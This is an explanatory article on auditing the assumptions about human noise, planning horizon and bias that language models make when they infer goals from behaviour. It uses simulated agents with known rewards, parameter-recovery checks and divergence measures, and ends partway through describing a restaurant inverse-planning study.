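# Testing what language models assume about human rationality with simulated agents

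## What a language model assumes when it explains a person's choices

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists, cognitive scientists and designers of assistive robots have developed formal methods for it. Some newer methods use a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The model estimates how likely a person with a given goal is to act in a certain way, and a short calculation turns those estimates into a conclusion about the person's goal. The estimates depend on unstated assumptions about how error-prone, far-sighted and biased people are. An experimenter can try to recover these assumptions by testing the model on simulated agents, which are programs that choose actions based on a reward, beliefs and biases that the experimenter has set.

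Saying that a language model "assumes" something about people means only that its answers match those of a rule with that assumption built in, regardless of how the model works internally.

### From a choice to a preference

Any inference from actions to goals needs a behaviour model, a rule that gives the probability of each action a person might take, given their goal, beliefs and situation. The most common one is softmax choice, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

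P(a | g) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′))

Here U(a) is the utility of action a to someone with goal g, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to that person. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very large β they almost always take the best option. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard form of the rule to a 1959 work by Luce and writes it without β, which is the same as setting β = 1. Other writers use a temperature, which is 1/β, and call people who follow the rule noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational.

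Bayes' rule runs the behaviour model backwards:

P(g | a) = P(a | g)·P(g) / P(a)

P(g) is the prior, how probable the goal seemed before the person acted. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed action if the person has that goal. Cognitive scientists call the whole procedure inverse planning.

Suppose a colleague chooses tea over coffee. An observer starts with even odds on which drink the colleague prefers, and assumes the preferred drink is worth 2 units of utility more to them than the other. If the observer assumes β = 1, the softmax rule gives a tea-lover an 88% chance of taking tea and a coffee-lover a 12% chance, so the observer ends up 88% sure that the colleague prefers tea. If the observer assumes β = 0.25, the two chances are 62% and 38%, and the observer ends up only 62% sure. An assistant that acts on a preference once it is 80% sure would start bringing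 tea in the first case but not in the second. With β = 0.25, the observer would have to see the colleague choose tea four times in a row to become 88% sure.

This rule's predictions depend only on the product of β and utility. A utility gap of 2 units at β = 0.25 predicts the same choices as a gap of half a unit at β = 1, so a value of β means little without a fixed utility scale.

Besides noise, an observer has to make assumptions about a person's planning horizon, which is how many steps ahead the person looks. A student who goes to a party the night before an exam may care little about the grade, or may care a good deal but not be thinking ahead to the exam. The observer also has to make assumptions about biases, which are systematic departures from maximising expected utility. Biases do not cancel out over many observations, as random errors tend to. Suppose someone sincerely wants to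 stop smoking but buys a packet every evening. An observer who allows only for noise will treat each purchase as further evidence that the person wants to smoke, and will be nearly certain of it after a month. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes the general point, citing earlier work by Evans and colleagues, that repeated suboptimal actions lead to wrong inferences when the observer assumes noisy rationality.

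### How a language model supplies the likelihood

In older systems, the programmer writes out the whole behaviour model. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023) models a human and a robot who cooperate in a small grid world to fetch one of four coloured gems. A planning algorithm scores each move for each possible gem, and a softmax rule with an explicit temperature turns the scores into probabilities, so anyone can read the assumed noise level off the equation and change it. The human also gives the robot an instruction, such as a request for the blue key, and the system uses GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to estimate the probability of the wording. That half of the behaviour model is therefore inside GPT-3 and not written out. The combined system's guesses about the goal closely matched those of human observers (a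 correlation of 0.96), but that figure doesn't show which assumptions about speakers came from GPT-3.

Computing a plan for every hypothesis takes a lot of computation in realistic settings, so researchers began using language models to estimate how likely actions are as well. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), along with a benchmark of 600 two-option questions about people looking for objects in an apartment. For each hypothesis, BIP-ALM gives a language model a short prompt that states the goal, the state of the apartment and the places where the person thinks the object might be. The prompt ends at the word "action", and the program records the probability the model assigns to the person's actual next action. The program represents someone who doubts that the glass is in the microwave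 by removing the microwave from the list of places. It multiplies the recorded probabilities over the steps of the episode, together with terms for how the person's beliefs change, and compares the two hypotheses by the ratio of their results.

In one of the examples, a woman named Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that holds two cupcakes and a plate. Assuming she is looking for a water glass, the language model made her opening the microwave 1.82 times as probable if she thinks there is one inside as if she doesn't. An observer who started from even odds and had no other evidence would then be about 65% sure that she thinks so. In the tea example, the same strength of evidence would correspond to a β of roughly 0.3. The comparison is loose because no one has said how much utility Elizabeth attaches to a water glass. A reader can look up the noise level in the grid world but not here,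 because the 1.82 came from the weights of a neural network.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their language models, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, on 20,000 examples from synthetic videos in which a planning program chose the actions, so the models' expectations about people came partly from how that planner behaved. With LLaMA 2, the system answered 76.7% of the questions correctly after fine-tuning and 59.7% without it. People scored 93% on a sample of the questions, and GPT-4V, one of the strongest general models at the time, scored 44%. These language models are now long out of date, but the design is still in use.

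Accuracy on two-option questions is weak evidence of whether the attributed noise level is reasonable, because the system gets a question right whenever the correct hypothesis receives the higher number. A likelihood ratio of 182 would have earned the same mark as 1.82, although a ratio of 182 would have left the observer more than 99% sure. Jin and colleagues concede that the action likelihoods are sometimes inaccurate, which they attribute to the language models occasionally failing at planning.

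Later systems use the language model for more of the inference. In *AutoToM* (2025), it proposes hypotheses about the person's mental state and estimates every conditional probability in the calculation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses the language model to generate hypotheses about an agent's preferences and judge how likely each action is under each hypothesis, then computes the Bayesian update with ordinary arithmetic. In one variant, the language model receives the prior and the full table of likelihoods and does the update itself. Comparing the two versions is useful because a wrong conclusion can come from either a poor model of behaviour or an error in the arithmetic.

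A forward question is about what a person will do, given their goal, and an inverse question is about what they want or believe, given what they did. BIP-ALM puts only forward questions to its language model and uses Bayes' rule for the inversion. A user who describes a friend's behaviour to a chatbot and asks what the friend wants is asking an inverse question. A language model's answers to the two kinds of question would be consistent if it relied on one coherent account of behaviour and did the arithmetic correctly, but nothing in its training guarantees this. There is some reason to trust the forward answers more, because people write about actions more often, and more accurately, than about the goals behind them.

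### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that watching people, for however long, cannot establish how rational they are without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, paired with a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer does, every reward function would still fit that behaviour when paired with some planner. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the same behaviour regardless.

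The natural reply is that such planners are contrived and that a sensible observer should prefer simple explanations. Most of the paper deals with this reply. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest available:

- the person wants nothing and just behaves this way;
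- the person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, and is perfectly rational;
- the person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and is perfectly irrational.

They also show that for any sensible explanation, there is another of about the same complexity in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. Softmax choice has this symmetry too. An observer who sets β to −1 assumes the colleague reliably chooses the drink they like less, so after seeing the cup of tea, the observer becomes 88% sure that the colleague prefers coffee.

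What counts as simple depends on the programming language, and the claim that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by examples such as the difficulty of saying exactly how strong a given bias is in a given person. The mirror-image result does not depend on this conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself, because an assistant that mistook a person's preferences for their opposite would work against the person it was meant to help.

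People nonetheless judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that no one could have derived these from observation alone. Armstrong later proposed that language models could supply them. He argued that a model trained on human writing has absorbed the assumptions people use to explain each other's conduct, and that an engineer could draw them out with suitable questions. He gave GPT-3 a few prompts about a chess player's motives and found the answers sensible. He also noted two limitations. The proposal works only on descriptions of behaviour, so someone still has to connect the descriptions to real events, and a model may extend human concepts badly to situations that nobody has written about.

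The proposal seems right as far as it goes, but something still has to supply the missing assumptions. If a language model supplies them, its assumptions determine what the system concludes about people. More observation will not necessarily expose a bad assumption, because the system can still fit what it observes by attributing different goals to the person. Drawing the assumptions from human writing does not guarantee that they are accurate either. Writers may describe each other as more purposeful than they are, and Liu and colleagues found that several leading models of 2024 expect people to be more rational than they are.

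The impossibility result applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Simulated agents help because the experimenter who programmed them knows both their reward and their planner. Forward questions help for a similar reason. When the prompt states what the person wants, the reward is given, and the predicted behaviour provides some evidence about the planner the model assumes. This does not remove the ambiguity completely, because the model may attach its own utilities to the stated goal (it might, for instance, treat a second hundred dollars as worth less than the first).

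### What a model attributes to people and how it behaves itself

The noise, horizon and biases that a language model attributes to people can differ from those in its own decisions, just as a driving instructor can predict that a learner will stall the car without being prone to stalling it. Evidence about one is therefore not evidence about the other. The wording of a question can determine which of the two a test measures. Liu and colleagues asked models in one task which of two gambles a human participant would choose, and in another which gamble "you" would choose. The second wording does not quite isolate the model's own behaviour, because they used it to have the model stand in for a participant.

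Much recent work concerns models' own choices. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that newer OpenAI models choose with less noise than people do. Such a model could still predict that people's choices are very noisy, or not noisy at all. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) presents games for inferring how many rounds of "I think that you think" reasoning a model itself carries out, up to ten.

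Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make the most elaborate attempt in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had language models play three games about shared resources and estimated from the moves each model's preferences, along with its β, its discounting of the future, how often it planned only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat itself and its rate of random lapses. Accounting for these imperfections improved predictions of new choices. However, they warn that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making, the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann described for humans.

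In games, a model's own behaviour is hard to separate from the behaviour it attributes to others, because a good move depends on what the player expects from the opponent. Abels and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiannan Xu and others that uses this dependence to infer, from models' choices in simple games, what the models assume about their opponents' reasoning. That question is closely related to the one here, but the experimenter can infer the assumptions only from the model's own play, and so can mistake an error in that play for a belief about the opponent.

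### An audit in four steps

A direct test of the attributed assumptions would go roughly as follows.

1. The experimenter builds simulated agents with known rewards, beliefs, noise levels, horizons and biases, and records what they do. One might be a tea-drinker with β = 0.25.
2. The experimenter puts forward and inverse questions about these agents to the language model. The standard of comparison is a reference observer, a program that makes the exact Bayesian inference with the agent's true behaviour model.
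3. From the answers, the experimenter estimates the attributed parameters, that is, the β, horizon and biases under which a written-down behaviour model best reproduces what the language model said. The estimation method itself needs a check, called parameter recovery: simulate answers from known parameter values and see whether the method returns them.
4. The experimenter repeats the questions with one feature changed, such as how tired the person is, how much is at stake or merely the person's name. These are counterfactual queries. Tiredness ought to affect the attributed noise, and a change of name ought not to.

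As an example with invented numbers, suppose the language model has the sizes of the utility gaps and enough of the tea-drinker's earlier choices to infer that those choices are erratic. The reference observer starts from even odds on a new pair of drinks and becomes 62% sure of the preference after one choice. If the language model's answer is 88%, that fits a β of 1, four times the true value. A single answer like that could also come from an arithmetic error or an uneven prior, so the second step includes forward questions and the third needs many answers.

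As of December 2026, no known study has run all four steps of the audit, so the full audit is still a proposal, but researchers have carried out parts of it separately. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* comes close to the first two steps by comparing a language model's inferences about an agent's preferences with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. Liu and colleagues asked both forward and inverse questions and fitted 18 behavioural models to some of GPT-4-Turbo's forward answers, which is essentially the third step. However, the choices in their data came from human participants, whose true utilities and biases are unknown.

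## Building simulated agents whose rewards, beliefs and biases are known

Human volunteers cannot supply the known answers that the audit needs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter cannot choose which biases a volunteer has, because people show a mixture of them. They also argue that the experimenter cannot know for certain what the volunteer wants, because any measurement relies on assumptions about how wants show up in behaviour or speech. A simulated agent avoids both problems because the experimenter sets its biases and rewards.

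Not all simulated people have known rewards, beliefs and biases. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to impersonate "Jerry who cares a lot about fairness" and recorded how Jerry responded to offers to split $10. This Jerry rejected lopsided splits, while a Jerry described only as a human rejected offers below about $2. Both are believable, but nobody set Jerry's concern for fairness to a number, so there is no true value to check an inference against. Testing one language model on people simulated by another would also be partly circular, because the two models may share the assumptions being tested.

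### One planner and the changes to it

The usual starting point is an agent that plans perfectly. In each situation, or state, s, the agent picks an action a, which leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and brings a reward r. The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·[r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

V(s) = max Q(s, a)

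The sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the available actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Together the two lines form the Bellman equation. A program solves it by setting V to zero for every state, then recomputing both lines until the values converge. The perfect planner takes the action with the highest Q, and the experimenter makes every other agent by changing one part of this procedure.

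A noisy agent chooses its action by the softmax rule, with Q(s, a) in place of U(a). Its planning can also account for this noise. The agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) choose noisily but plan as if they will always choose the best action. Chan and colleagues replace the maximum in the second line with an average over the agent's own noisy choices, so their agent allows for its future mistakes. On a path beside a cliff, this agent may keep back from the edge, while one with the same β that ignores its future mistakes walks along it.

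To shorten the planning horizon, the experimenter stops the calculation after h rounds:

V(s, h) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a)·[r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′, h − 1)], with V(s, 0) = 0

Suppose a walker stands in a corridor with a 1-point prize two steps to the left and a 10-point prize five steps to the right. The walk ends at the first prize reached, and γ is just under 1. A walker with a horizon of 2, 3 or 4 steps goes left because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to count the larger prize. With a horizon of 5 or more, it goes right.

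Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + k·d, where k sets how steep the discounting is. Unlike discounting by a constant factor, it makes preferences reverse as time passes. With k = 1 and d counted in days, an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30th day comes it takes the $100. A planner therefore needs a further assumption, which is what the agent expects of its future self. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write the value of an action d steps ahead as

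EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + k·d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where E is the average over what may happen next. A Naive agent predicts its next action a′ as if its future self would go on discounting from today's standpoint. A Sophisticated agent predicts a′ with the delay reset to zero, which is how its future self will in fact choose.

For example, an agent with k = 1 might value donuts at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. The café is six steps away, and the direct path passes the donut shop after four. From the start, the café is worth 10/7, or 1.43, and the donuts 6/5, or 1.20, so the Naive agent sets off for the café. At the shop door, the donuts are worth 6 and the café only 3.33, so it stops there. The Sophisticated agent foresees that it would stop at the shop. If a detour around the shop adds one step, the café is worth 1.25, still more than the donuts' 1.20, so the agent takes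 the detour. If the detour adds two steps, the café is worth only 1.11, so the agent goes straight for the donuts.

Other agents plan well with the wrong probabilities. Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over chance events, by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling:

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

If a step goes where intended 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time each, an agent with n = 2 plans as if the step succeeded 97% of the time. The optimism bias multiplies each probability by exp(ω·[r + γ·V(s′)]) before rescaling, so good outcomes look likelier when ω is positive and bad outcomes look likelier when ω is negative. Another bias distorts the rewards, replacing a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size with −c·log(1 + r). An agent with c = 2 refuses a coin toss that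 would win it 100 points or lose it 10.

An agent with a false map has correct preferences and a correct method but is mistaken about which state it is in, for example about whether a restaurant is open. Its plan uses a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s)·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·[r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(b′)]

Here b′ is the agent's belief after it uses Bayes' rule to update on what it observes in the next state. The agent plans as if its beliefs about the world were correct, while the program moves it through the true world.

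Limited attention is the most recent addition. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), a simulated driver first selects a set C of objects to take into account and then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The driver selects C with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λ·n(C))

V(C) is the reward the resulting plan would actually get, |C| is the number of objects in the set, which represents mental effort, and n(C) is the number of objects of one type, such as ice patches. Each type has its own bias weight λ. A driver with a negative weight for ice tends to overlook it and so drives onto it without expecting to slip.

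Most of these changes have a setting that restores the perfect planner: a very large β or h, k = 0, n = 1, ω = 0 or a true belief. The distortion of gains and losses has no such setting, because the logarithm shrinks large rewards whatever the value of c. To vary loss aversion alone, an experimenter would have to leave gains undistorted.

### What earlier populations of agents have shown

Researchers built these agents to test methods of reward inference, mostly before anyone used language models for this purpose. Their findings are directly relevant to the audit's design.

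Evans and colleagues found that a single path usually has several good explanations. Their program jointly inferred an agent's utilities, beliefs, noise level and type of discounting. From a path where the agent headed for the café but ended up with donuts, it inferred that the agent was either very noisy or Naive, and that a Naive agent must value the café only slightly more than the donuts. When the agent took the long way to the café, past a closed noodle shop, there was a third possible explanation, that the agent wanted noodles and falsely believed the shop was open. People who explained the same paths in their own words gave a similar range of explanations.

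In another test, the agent chose donuts on two of three occasions, and the program still gave a 59% probability that it preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 27 (54%) agreed. The similar figures are weak evidence that people reason as the program does, because the sample is small and a share of people is not the same quantity as a probability. The program's own result is more useful here because a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts, so the three episodes can distinguish between two observers with different assumptions.

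Many situations do not reveal whether an observer has recognised an agent's bias. Shah and colleagues generated random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares and placed six kinds of agent in them: optimal, Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, and either overconfident or underconfident about where a step would lead. Each kind was tested with and without softmax noise. They scored an observer by how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards the observer had inferred. An observer that assumed optimal behaviour scored 87% of the maximum after watching the noiseless optimal agents, and between 86% and 88% after watching the noiseless Naive, Sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that this observer only had to notice where an agent ended up, since that was usually the best square. A language model could therefore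 score well on these grids without registering the bias.

An agent's preferences can even be harder to infer when it is perfectly rational. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic under four possible sets of preferences, one of which put a large weight on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swung off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, which gave the observer about half the information needed to be certain of their preferences. Noise in an agent's choices can also help. A perfectly rational colleague who prefers tea by 2 units and one who prefers it by 0.1 both choose tea every time. If their choices are noisy, with β = 1, the first chooses tea 88% of the time and the second 52%, so repeated choices reveal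 the strength of the preference. The observer benefits only if they model the agent correctly, and a wrong model can leave them worse off than making no inference.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has widened the range of agents. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) simulated robot arms that act at random part of the time, reach for a point offset from the true goal, circle around the wrong place, or gesture towards a target without picking anything up. They trained a neural network on examples of such behaviour paired with the true rewards, without specifying how the rewards lead to the behaviour. The rewards it inferred from gestures alone were good enough to train another arm to carry an object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% using the true rewards. The network performed much better on consistently wrong behaviour than on very noisy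 behaviour, which makes sense because an observer can correct for a constant offset once it knows the offset, whereas random moves destroy information. It also did nearly as well as possible on the agents of Shah and colleagues. The method works only if the agents behave the same way in training and in use, which an experimenter with simulated agents can guarantee. A network of this kind could serve as an approximate reference observer when a world is too large for an exact calculation.

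A biased agent can still act optimally. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) simulated a walker with two possible destinations and several equally short routes to each. The walker always went north first on the way to one destination and east first on the way to the other. A recogniser that assumed optimal behaviour, and so treated all shortest routes alike, scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly what guessing would achieve. Recognisers trained on seven examples of the habit per destination scored 1 after seeing a fifth of the route. The comparison favoured the trained recognisers, since only they had seen the habit beforehand. But no value of β, horizon or discount rate can describe this kind of agent, and testing a language model on one would show whether the model learns a person's habits from examples or relies on a general assumption that people act efficiently.

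All these agents choose in fixed ways. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider agents that are still learning which actions are rewarded. Such agents may look irrational at first and behave more steadily later.

### Choosing situations and parameter values

An experimenter should pick situations in which the candidate agents act differently, which takes some calculation. In the corridor, a walker with a long horizon and a discount factor of 0.4 goes left, like a walker with a horizon of 3, because it discounts the distant 10 points to less than the nearby 1. A language model's predictions for this corridor therefore could not show which kind of short-sightedness it attributes to people. Raising the distant prize to 1,000 points makes the discounting walker go right, while the walker with the short horizon still goes left. Wilson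 and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend simulating all the candidate models before running an experiment, and redesigning the experiment if their behaviour does not differ visibly.

Stating rewards in numbers removes one source of ambiguity. Banerjee and colleagues give their driver 100 points for reaching the goal and subtract 10 for hitting a traffic cone, 100 for hitting a parked car and 1 or 2 for each move. Choices depend only on the product of β and utility, so a prediction that someone who "likes" tea will take it 70% of the time is consistent with many values of β. If tea is stated to be worth 2 points more than the alternative, the same prediction implies a β of about 0.4, provided the language model treats the points as the person's actual utilities.

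The experimenter should cross the parameter values, so that each noise level occurs with each horizon and each belief. Three noise levels, three horizons and two beliefs make 18 agents. If all the short-sighted agents were also the noisy ones, a language model that responded only to erratic behaviour would seem to track the horizon. Shah and colleagues crossed noise with every bias, and Banerjee and colleagues got a similar effect by drawing three bias weights independently for each of 1,000 drivers. The same principle applies to preferences, as with the 624 simulated flight customers in the next section.

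The experimenter also needs to shuffle the names of places. A language model is trained on a lot of text about donuts and willpower, so it may attribute a detour around a donut shop to temptation without working through the agent's options. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) handles a similar problem by filling its test documents with fictional names, dates and relationships, so that the answers depend on facts created for each test. For the audit, the experimenter could call the places K and M and swap the labels between trials. However, invented labels leave out some of what the audit is meant to test, because a model's assumptions about people include how they behave around donuts. Running each test with both real and invented names would show how much of an answer comes from the story and how much from the agent's choices.

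### Turning behaviour into text

A simulated agent produces a list of states and actions, which has to be described to a language model. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, for example, an agent walks between rooms to one of three restaurants, and must be in certain rooms to tell whether a restaurant is open. The prompts list the rooms, the restaurants, every permitted move and the rooms from which each restaurant is visible. At each step, a further message gives the agent's location, what it can see and where it can go next. This detail makes a wrong answer less likely to come from misreading the map.

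It is hard to give a language model and a reference observer the same information. The prompt described restaurants as "almost always open", while the reference observer's agent began with a 95% belief that each restaurant was open and made a random move 1% of the time. The prompt specified neither number. A language model that took "almost always" to mean 80% would reach different conclusions from the reference observer even if the two agreed about how rational people are. The simplest remedy is to state the probability that a restaurant is open in at least some versions of the prompt. The rate of random moves often can't be stated, because in many tests the language model is supposed to estimate or assume it.

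Ordinary narrative words can reveal the answer. "She wandered over to K" suggests noise, "she gave in and stopped at K" suggests temptation, and "she went to M, not knowing it was closed" states the false belief. Coletta and colleagues' phrase about Jerry and fairness would do the same in an inverse question. Using a plain log of moves generated from a template avoids this, as does giving every description the same length and detail and listing the options in random order.

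The description also has to present the agent as a person, because if the prompt mentions a simulated agent, the answers show what the language model assumes about programs. Each situation needs several paraphrases, since small changes in wording have sharply lowered language models' scores on similar tests, according to earlier work described in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. If the estimated β changes with the paraphrase, the estimate partly reflects the wording.

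### Testing the estimation method before the language model

Before questioning a language model, the experimenter has to know that the estimation method works. Parameter recovery is the standard check among psychologists who fit models to human choices. In a simple example from *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, the simulated learner has a learning rate of 0.2 and a β of 3, and the fit should return values close to those.

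The audit estimates an observer's assumptions about an agent, so its estimation method also needs to be tested on observers whose assumptions are known. The experimenter would write versions of the reference observer that assume a chosen β or horizon, some matching the agent's true value and others not. These programs would answer the same questions as the language model, in the same format, and the method should recover the assumptions the experimenter chose.

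The method can fail in the tea example, where the utility gap is 2. It can infer an assumed β of 1 from an answer of 88%, but an observer that assumes β = 3 is 99.8% sure. If answers come in whole percentages, this observer reports 100%, as does any observer that assumes a β above about 2.6, and the method would infer an infinite β. Without this check, an experimenter who got 100% from a language model might conclude that it expects people to be perfectly rational. Cutting the utility gap to 0.5 avoids this, because the observer with β = 3 then reports 82%.

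Wilson and Collins found limits of this kind in ordinary choice data. They simulated 1,000 learners, each making 1,000 choices between two slot machines, and recovered β well when it lay between 1 and 10 but less well outside that range. They advise testing the range of values that real data are likely to produce, and plotting the recovered values against the true ones. A correlation alone can mislead, since a method that always returned twice the true β would still produce a perfect correlation. They also suggest checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other when the true ones are not. In the audit, such a correlation between horizon and discount factor would mean that the method was offsetting errors in one with errors in the other, as it would in the first version of the corridor.

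The same experiment can recover one bias well and another poorly. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and used 125 drives by each to estimate their bias weights. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well but the weight for parked cars poorly. Overlooking a parked car had such bad consequences that drivers usually took it into account whatever their bias, so the weight had little effect on how they drove. If a language model's answers implied no bias about parked cars, nobody could tell whether the model assumed no bias or the scenes failed to reveal the one it assumed.

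The method also has to identify the right kind of assumption. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports a similar test of rival models of human learning, in which the researchers simulated data from each model and fitted all the models to each data set. The model that had generated the data always performed best. For the audit, the rivals would include an observer that expects noise, one that expects short horizons and one that expects hyperbolic discounting.

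The reference observer should calculate exactly wherever the world is small enough. An approximate observer would add its own errors, which the experimenter might blame on the language model. When Shah and colleagues inferred the rewards of optimal agents with an exact planner, they obtained 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 87% when a neural network learned the planner from examples.

Wilson and Collins describe successful recovery as a best case, because the simulated data come from the same model that the experimenter fits. A language model's answers may follow none of the candidate rules, or follow different ones in different situations. The method will return a β even then, so the experimenter should set aside some answers and check whether the fitted assumptions predict them.

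## Comparing a language model's predictions and inferences with known agents

An experimenter can compare a language model with the agents in two ways. In the forward comparison, the experimenter checks the model's answers to forward questions against the probabilities that the agent's program uses. In the inverse comparison, the experimenter checks the model's answers to inverse questions against the reference observer's answers.

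For inverse answers, the reference observer is a better standard than the agent's true goal. After a colleague with β = 0.25 chooses tea once, the right answer is a 62% probability that the colleague prefers tea. A language model that answers 99% will seem to beat the reference observer whenever the colleague prefers tea. But 38% of colleagues who make this choice prefer coffee, and for them an answer of 99% is badly wrong.

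### Measuring the gap

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and any other scores lower. Suppose the colleague does prefer tea and so takes it 62% of the time, while a language model predicts tea with a probability of 88%. The model scores −0.13 when the colleague takes tea and −2.12 when the colleague takes coffee, which averages −0.88. Predicting the true 62% would average −0.66, and even predicting 50% would average −0.69, which is better than the model's score.

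The log score needs only a record of actions, so it also works for real people, whose true probabilities nobody knows. With a simulated agent, the experimenter can compare the two sets of probabilities directly, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/q(a))

Here p(a) is the true probability of action a, and q(a) is the predicted probability. The result is the average log score lost by predicting q when p is true, which is 0.22 in the example. It is zero only when p and q are identical.

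The same formula works for inverse answers, with the reference observer's probabilities as p and the language model's as q. The order matters because, with the reference observer first, the divergence becomes very large if the language model assigns almost no probability to a goal that the evidence still allows. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, chose this order because they consider it worse to discard a plausible hypothesis too early than to keep an implausible one too long. They also raise every probability below one in a million to that value, since a single zero could make the divergence infinite. The total variation distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are always finite. The first is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, or 0.26 for the tea example, and the second is a symmetric variant of KL.

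Many studies report a correlation instead, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. As with parameter recovery, it can mislead because it ignores how far each set moves. Suppose the colleague chooses between tea and five other drinks, and the language model predicts the choices as if β were 1 when it is really 0.25:

| Utility advantage of tea | True chance of tea (β = 0.25) | Predicted chance of tea (β = 1) |
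|---|---|---|
| −2 | 38% | 12% |
| −1 | 44% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 73% |
| 2 | 62% | 88% |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.997, but the implied β is four times too high and the average KL divergence is 0.11. A language model that always answered 50% would have an average divergence of only 0.015, but no correlation.

The experimenter can see the error by converting both columns to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fitting a straight line. The slope is 4, the ratio of the implied β to the true β. A comparison should therefore report the slope as well as the correlation.

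Real language models can combine a fairly high correlation with a wrong slope. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model gave to statements such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen", with and without a preceding sentence of evidence. They compared the change in log odds with the change that Bayes' theorem implies given the model's own likelihoods. For Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.74 and the slope 0.46, so its log odds moved less than half as far as they should have. Every model they tested had a slope below 1. Random error in the estimated likelihoods flattens the fitted line, which may explain some of the shortfall. The models were also small and had no chat training.

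### The restaurant study

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham made the inverse comparison using the walker and three restaurants described earlier. In their first study, the walker can at first see only the Chinese restaurant, walks far enough to see whether the Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the path fits someone who prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it is open, the path doesn't fit any firm order of preference.

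GPT-4o assigned probabilities to 20 hypotheses about the walker's tastes, which started out equally likely at 5% each. In the one-shot condition, it was given the situation and the walker's moves and gave the 20 probabilities directly. In the main condition, it answered separate questions about how likely each move was under each hypothesis, and a program applied Bayes' rule to the answers. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the right hypothesis got a probability of 48.4% in the main condition and 1.2% in the one-shot condition. The one-shot result was therefore less accurate than ignoring the walker's moves and keeping the initial 5%.

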